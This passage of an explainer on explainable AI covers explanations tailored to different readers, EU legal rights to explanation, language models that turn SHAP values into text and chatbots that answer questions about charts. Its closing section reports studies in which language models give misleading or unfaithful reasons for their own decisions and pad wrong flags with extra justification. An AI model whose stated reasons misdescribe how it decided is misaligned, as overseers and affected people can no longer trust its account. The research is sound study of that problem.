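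But people with the same job can need different amounts of explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman and colleagues, 2026), six of the clinicians questioned said their need for an explanation depended on how complex the case was. A nurse said a tool that allocates beds needs little explanation, unlike one that has to tell pneumonia from a similar lung disease. Two clinicians said the need depended on experience, and a senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more.

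Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust, and less as clinicians gain expertise and get used to a tool. This reasonably explains what makes people willing to use a system, but not when they need to catch its errors. If a hospital's patients change and a familiar model becomes less accurate, an experienced user who has stopped reading the explanations may be slower to notice.

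Suresh and colleagues object to matching by role for a more general reason, which is that job titles combine what a person knows with what the person wants to do. Their framework separates the two and divides what people want into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. A moderator's long-term goal might be to keep a forum civil, today's objective to clear the queue, and the current task to decide whether one comment is an insult. If the moderator later reports a recurring error to the developers, the long-term goal is the same, but the task now requires examples of what the classifier gets wrong and some idea of why.

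Their approach is more accurate but harder to apply. Rating a reader's knowledge in their three areas (machine learning, subject matter and social setting) as high or low gives eight kinds of reader, even before considering goals. No platform will build that many screens, so a practical compromise is to choose the opening screen by task and let people open more detail whatever their job title. This keeps the convenience of roles without assuming, for instance, that no moderator understands statistics.

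A reader's knowledge should also affect how cautious an explanation is. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that gave plain-language explanations. Polished explanations can convince people of a wrong diagnosis, and this effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training. The readers who most need plain-language explanations may therefore also be the most easily misled by them.

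### The same comment for four readers

Suppose a user reports the comment "sick performance" as abuse. The platform's classifier scores it 0.20, below the 0.50 threshold for flagging, so a moderator sees it only because of the report. The moderator takes "sick" as an insult and removes the comment. Its author wants to appeal, a journalist is investigating whether the platform mistakes slang for abuse, and an auditor is examining the classifier.

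| Reader | Question | What the explanation could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Does this comment break the rules? | A user reported this comment. The classifier rates it 0.20, below the 0.50 needed for a flag. "Sick" can be praise next to "performance". |
| Author | Why did you remove my comment, and what can I do? | A moderator removed your comment under the rule against insults after another user reported it. Our software did not flag it. You can appeal through this link. |
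| Journalist | Does the classifier mistake slang for abuse? | The classifier scores "sick" alone 0.70, which it would flag, and "sick performance" 0.20, which it would not. Here are its error rates on 1,000 comments that contain slang, and a way to run your own. |
| Auditor | Are the classifier and its explanations reliable? | The scores for all four versions of the comment; SHAP values of +0.35 and −0.25 from a baseline of 0.10; an interaction of −0.50 between the words; LIME coefficients of +0.27 and −0.33; the settings and model version; and error rates for different groups of users. |

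These wordings are untested examples. Only the auditor's version includes attributions. The moderator's leaves them out because SHAP would colour "sick" red and give it a larger attribution than the one that offsets it. A hurried reader could take that as support for removing a comment that the classifier rates as harmless. The sentence about praise is less precise than the SHAP values, but it conveys the interaction between the two words, which the values do not show.

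The author's version is short for a different reason. A moderator made this decision, so an explanation of the classifier's score, however accurate, would not explain it. The author needs to know which rule the moderator applied and how to argue against it. If the comment had been just "sick", with a score of 0.70, the software would have flagged it, and the explanation should say so.

Journalists need results they can check and a sample large enough to support a story. One correctly classified comment is weak evidence of how the classifier handles slang in general. The auditor gets both LIME and SHAP because they rank the two words in opposite orders, which neither method would reveal alone. Since auditors may lack a developer's training, this most detailed version also needs the most context, including a plain explanation of the baseline and of how LIME weights its altered copies.

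### What the law requires for people affected

Some people affected by automated decisions in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation. *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Court's press release, reports that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the computation is not enough.

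The explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person sees.

The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Other EU laws cover different decisions and ask for different things.

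| Provision | Which decisions it covers | What the person must receive or can request | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
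| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems that significantly and adversely affect someone | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, in the Act as adopted |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions that hosting services, including social media platforms, place on users' content | The facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated means, and ways to contest it | 17 February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) |

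The date for Article 86 may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk systems listed in the Act include those used for recruitment, credit and life insurance, but not ordinary content moderation.

A SHAP chart could supply part of what the Court requires for credit decisions. It shows which personal data moved a score away from the average and by how much. But a chart of the ten largest attributions omits other data that the model used, and a feature with a SHAP value of zero may still have affected the result. An applicant also cannot tell from the chart how a different income would have changed the score, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, so the company would have to run the model again to find out.

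The explanation seems even less likely to help someone challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that even an accurate explanation seldom proves a particular decision wrong. SmarterArticles concludes that companies may give explanations that are legally defensible and almost useless. It's plausible that the explanations would be almost useless, but if the Court meant what it said about enabling people to challenge decisions, a useless explanation shouldn't be legally defensible.

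Article 86 requires an explanation of the whole decision, but attributions explain only the model's output. If the article applied to software like the Taiwanese hospital's, SHAP values would not be enough, because they did not cover the program that assigned the shifts.

Attributions fit the Digital Services Act least well. The comment's author can't learn from a value of +0.35 on "sick" which rule applies, whether the comment broke it or how to appeal. Highlighted words could still support a statement of reasons that gives this information. The tagged phrases that Calabrese and colleagues tested at Snapchat would be more useful for this than LIME or SHAP, because each tag links words in the post to part of the rule.

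## Turning attributions into text and dialogue

Three of the four readers of "sick performance" got sentences instead of SHAP values. A language model can write such sentences from the values. With the software in *ContextualSHAP*, each explanation takes about 15 seconds and costs less than two cents. The text is easier to read than a chart, but it can contain mistakes that the chart doesn't, and people who can't read the chart are unlikely to notice them.

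### From numbers to sentences

The usual pipeline computes SHAP values for one prediction, ranks the features by the size of their attributions, and puts the top few into a prompt for the language model. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) is typical. It describes the dataset, explains what SHAP values mean, and lists the applicant's details next to the averages for successful applicants. It also gives the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest attributions, followed by instructions on content and style. *ContextualSHAP* lets developers add a description of each feature, a preferred language and a reader level, either "general" or "expert".

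The text may misreport the attribution, or the attribution may misdescribe the model, in which case even an accurate report of it will mislead. For the phrase "sick performance", a language model could correctly report that SHAP gives "performance" a value of −0.25, but deleting the word would raise the score by 0.50.

The text may also misdescribe the attribution or add causes missing from it. *ContextualSHAP* includes a sample explanation for a patient whose predicted probability of liver disease is 0.76. The text correctly reports that a high level of the enzyme GGT raised the prediction by 0.20. It then suggests a liver or bile duct problem, "possibly due to alcohol use". The prediction model had only laboratory results, age and sex, so the remark about alcohol came from the language model's general knowledge. A patient could easily mistake it for a test finding.

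### How often the text contradicts the numbers

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about 400 people in public datasets. The decisions, some of them hypothetical, were to refuse credit, a promotion or a law school place, or to assign a student to remedial classes. Another language model extracted each explanation's claims about the features, and the researchers compared these claims with the data and the SHAP values.

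| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covered three features, so GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of nearly one feature per text on average. Today's strongest models probably make fewer mistakes than any of these five. But an organisation that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model.

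In 86 per cent of the cases where the text got the direction wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the promotion data, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience suggests stability. That is a sensible view of employees, but it misdescribes how the model treated experience. Such text can hide a model's faults, just as experts can when they screen out surprising explanations.

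These errors affected some groups more than others. Women in the promotion data were about twice as likely as men to have one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men.

The prompt can also lead a language model to make things up. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three listed features had lowered the predicted risk of failing. They were still assigned because the researchers had set the risk threshold at only 10 per cent. The texts should have explained this, but both Mistral models sometimes described strengths as weaknesses, and wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

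Even accurate texts can differ between groups of people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants and 12 per cent of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The disclaimer was true, but the texts were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other details. Leaving race and gender out of the prompt removed almost all the disclaimers, but not the plausible falsehoods, which came from details such as work experience.

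A second language model can catch some of these mistakes. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the ranks, directions and values from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections to the model that wrote the draft. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) also proposes a verifier that can reject a text. Comparing a text with the SHAP table cannot show whether the table describes the model correctly. A check limited to ranks, directions and values would also miss the remark about alcohol.

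### Writing for a particular reader

The user study in *ContextualSHAP* had only seven participants, five laypeople and two doctors. They rated how well they understood a SHAP chart alone, the chart with ordinary ChatGPT text, and the chart with text based on the added context. The laypeople's average rose from 1.55 out of 5 to 2.64 and then 3.28, so most of the gain came from having any text at all. The doctors' average rose from 3.25 to 3.9 and then 4.2. With the context-based text, the laypeople rated their understanding about as high as the doctors had rated theirs with the chart alone.

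Nobody tested what either group had understood, and a plausible but false sentence might have received the same ratings as a correct one. The developers found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual patient. They added a standing instruction that defines both and states that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes explanations for machine-learning engineers, subject experts and non-technical users. It chooses between SHAP, LIME and Anchors for each case. Average satisfaction scores for the three methods range from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, but a language model gave all the ratings, so they are not evidence that people would be satisfied. The researchers leave tests with people to future work. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also describes a system that adapts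 SHAP text, in its case for clinicians, patients and data scientists.

Better wording is of limited help if the reader has never heard of the features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, instead changed which features the model used. They asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about whether patients smoke. For each dataset they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and easy to understand. In the smoking model, age and weight replaced serum creatinine and a liver enzyme.

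Choosing understandable features instead of the most informative ones barely changed accuracy. The smoking models scored 75.5 per cent with understandable features and 75.4 per cent with the most informative ones, and the telecoms models scored 75.3 and 75.4 per cent. These figures average the accuracy on people who smoke (or leave) and people who don't. But smoking models with all 24 features averaged 83.1 per cent, so using only five seems to have lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. The telecoms models showed no such loss, averaging 73.3 per cent with all the features. The comparison between five features and all of them is rough because the researchers tuned only the five-feature models.

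A fixed template turned the SHAP values into sentences. Sixty people compared the two versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with understandable features about 65 per cent of the time for telecoms and 72 per cent for smoking. A further 59 people rated the explanations separately, and ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. The researchers didn't test comprehension. Another advantage of a five-feature model is that a short text can cover every feature.

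### Answering readers' questions

Readers can ask a chatbot about whatever the text leaves out, but even correct answers may not clear up a misreading. *Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One participant saw on a SHAP chart that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows why a negative contribution doesn't justify that conclusion.

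The interviewers then showed participants three kinds of explanation together, and afterwards gave them a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Neither approach reliably corrected their misreadings. Some participants thought a second chart confirmed their misreading of the first.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that also corrects the user. A language model works out what the user wants to know and checks it against a written description of what the current explanation can show. If someone looking at a SHAP chart asks whether a higher income would help, the chatbot explains why the chart can't show this, then displays one of how the score changes as income varies. Ordinary software computes the values and draws the charts, so the language model doesn't have to produce the numbers.

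The experiment had 316 participants. Some got SHAP charts, and others got charts of how the prediction changes with each feature. Within each group, some people saw only the chart and a brief note. Others used either the full chatbot or a limited version that only pointed out what the chart couldn't show. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six questions, the correct answer was that the chart didn't show the information.

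| Help before the test | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | SHAP: all questions | Other chart: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Limited chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Two of the overall SHAP scores don't match the separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the totals should be about 44 per cent with the note and 72 per cent with the full chatbot. The improvement is large whether we use the reported totals or these. People probably hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, because their scores on the answerable questions rose too.

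The chatbot users had more practice, however. They had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only the note. Even with the full chatbot, people missed about a third of the unanswerable questions. Participants made no decisions in the study, so it can't show whether reading the chart correctly would reduce overreliance.

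*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* did measure decisions. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, and two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. The researchers added a fifth group, which used a chatbot based on GPT-4, as a follow-up outside their registered plan.

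| What people had besides the prediction | Final accuracy | Agreed with the model | Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot that asked about the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. The GPT-4 chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard, but the scripted chatbots did not. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, probably because people with explanations also accepted more of the model's correct advice. Everyone would have done better by accepting every prediction.

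The figures in the last column are imprecise because the model was wrong on only three of the ten applications. According to the paper's summary, the conversational versions improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse on the one objective measure, which compared the features they said had influenced their decision with SHAP's ranking. That measure partly reflects agreement with the model, because someone could understand the ranking and still base their decision on other features.

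Both experiments used language-model chatbots, but only the one in *Explanation Navigator* was designed to tell people what an explanation couldn't show. Being told this might also make them more cautious about the model's advice, though nobody has tested that.

### When a language model explains its own decision

A platform could skip SHAP and ask a language model whether a post breaks the rules, and why. For "sick performance", the answer might be that "sick" is slang for impressive. A moderator would find this much clearer than +0.35 and −0.25, and could judge it as an argument about the post, like the hand-written explanations in the news experiments. But the reason is also generated text, so it may not describe how the model reached its decision, and the moderator has no table of values to check it against.

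One way to test such reasons is to see whether they help predict what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. For each pair, five other language models saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its stated reason. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

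normalised gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reason raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The measured gains were between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The stated reasons therefore seem to contain some information about how the model decides.

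Between 5 and 15 per cent of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The victims' sex had evidently affected its choice, but the stated principle gave no sign of this. Among the commercial models tested, larger ones were not consistently more faithful. Because the predictors were language models, the experiment can't show how much the reasons would help or mislead people.

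Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several options and state what information was missing from one they had rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints named information that was in the text. When the information was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, the models switched to the rejected option significantly more often after this than after an irrelevant sentence was added. The other two sets showed no significant difference, so the stated reason may have had little to do with the choice.

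Explanations that accompany mistakes are the most worrying for moderators. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that detects hate speech and uses language models to explain its decisions. The explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. When the system misclassified a text, the explanation tended to include extra details to justify the decision, so a moderator could get a longer explanation for a wrong flag than for a correct one.

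Readers may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw one response at a time and trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. It also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong answers. A moderator with time could test a stated reason by changing the post. If the model allowed "sick performance" because "sick" was praise there, its decision on "sick excuse" should be different.
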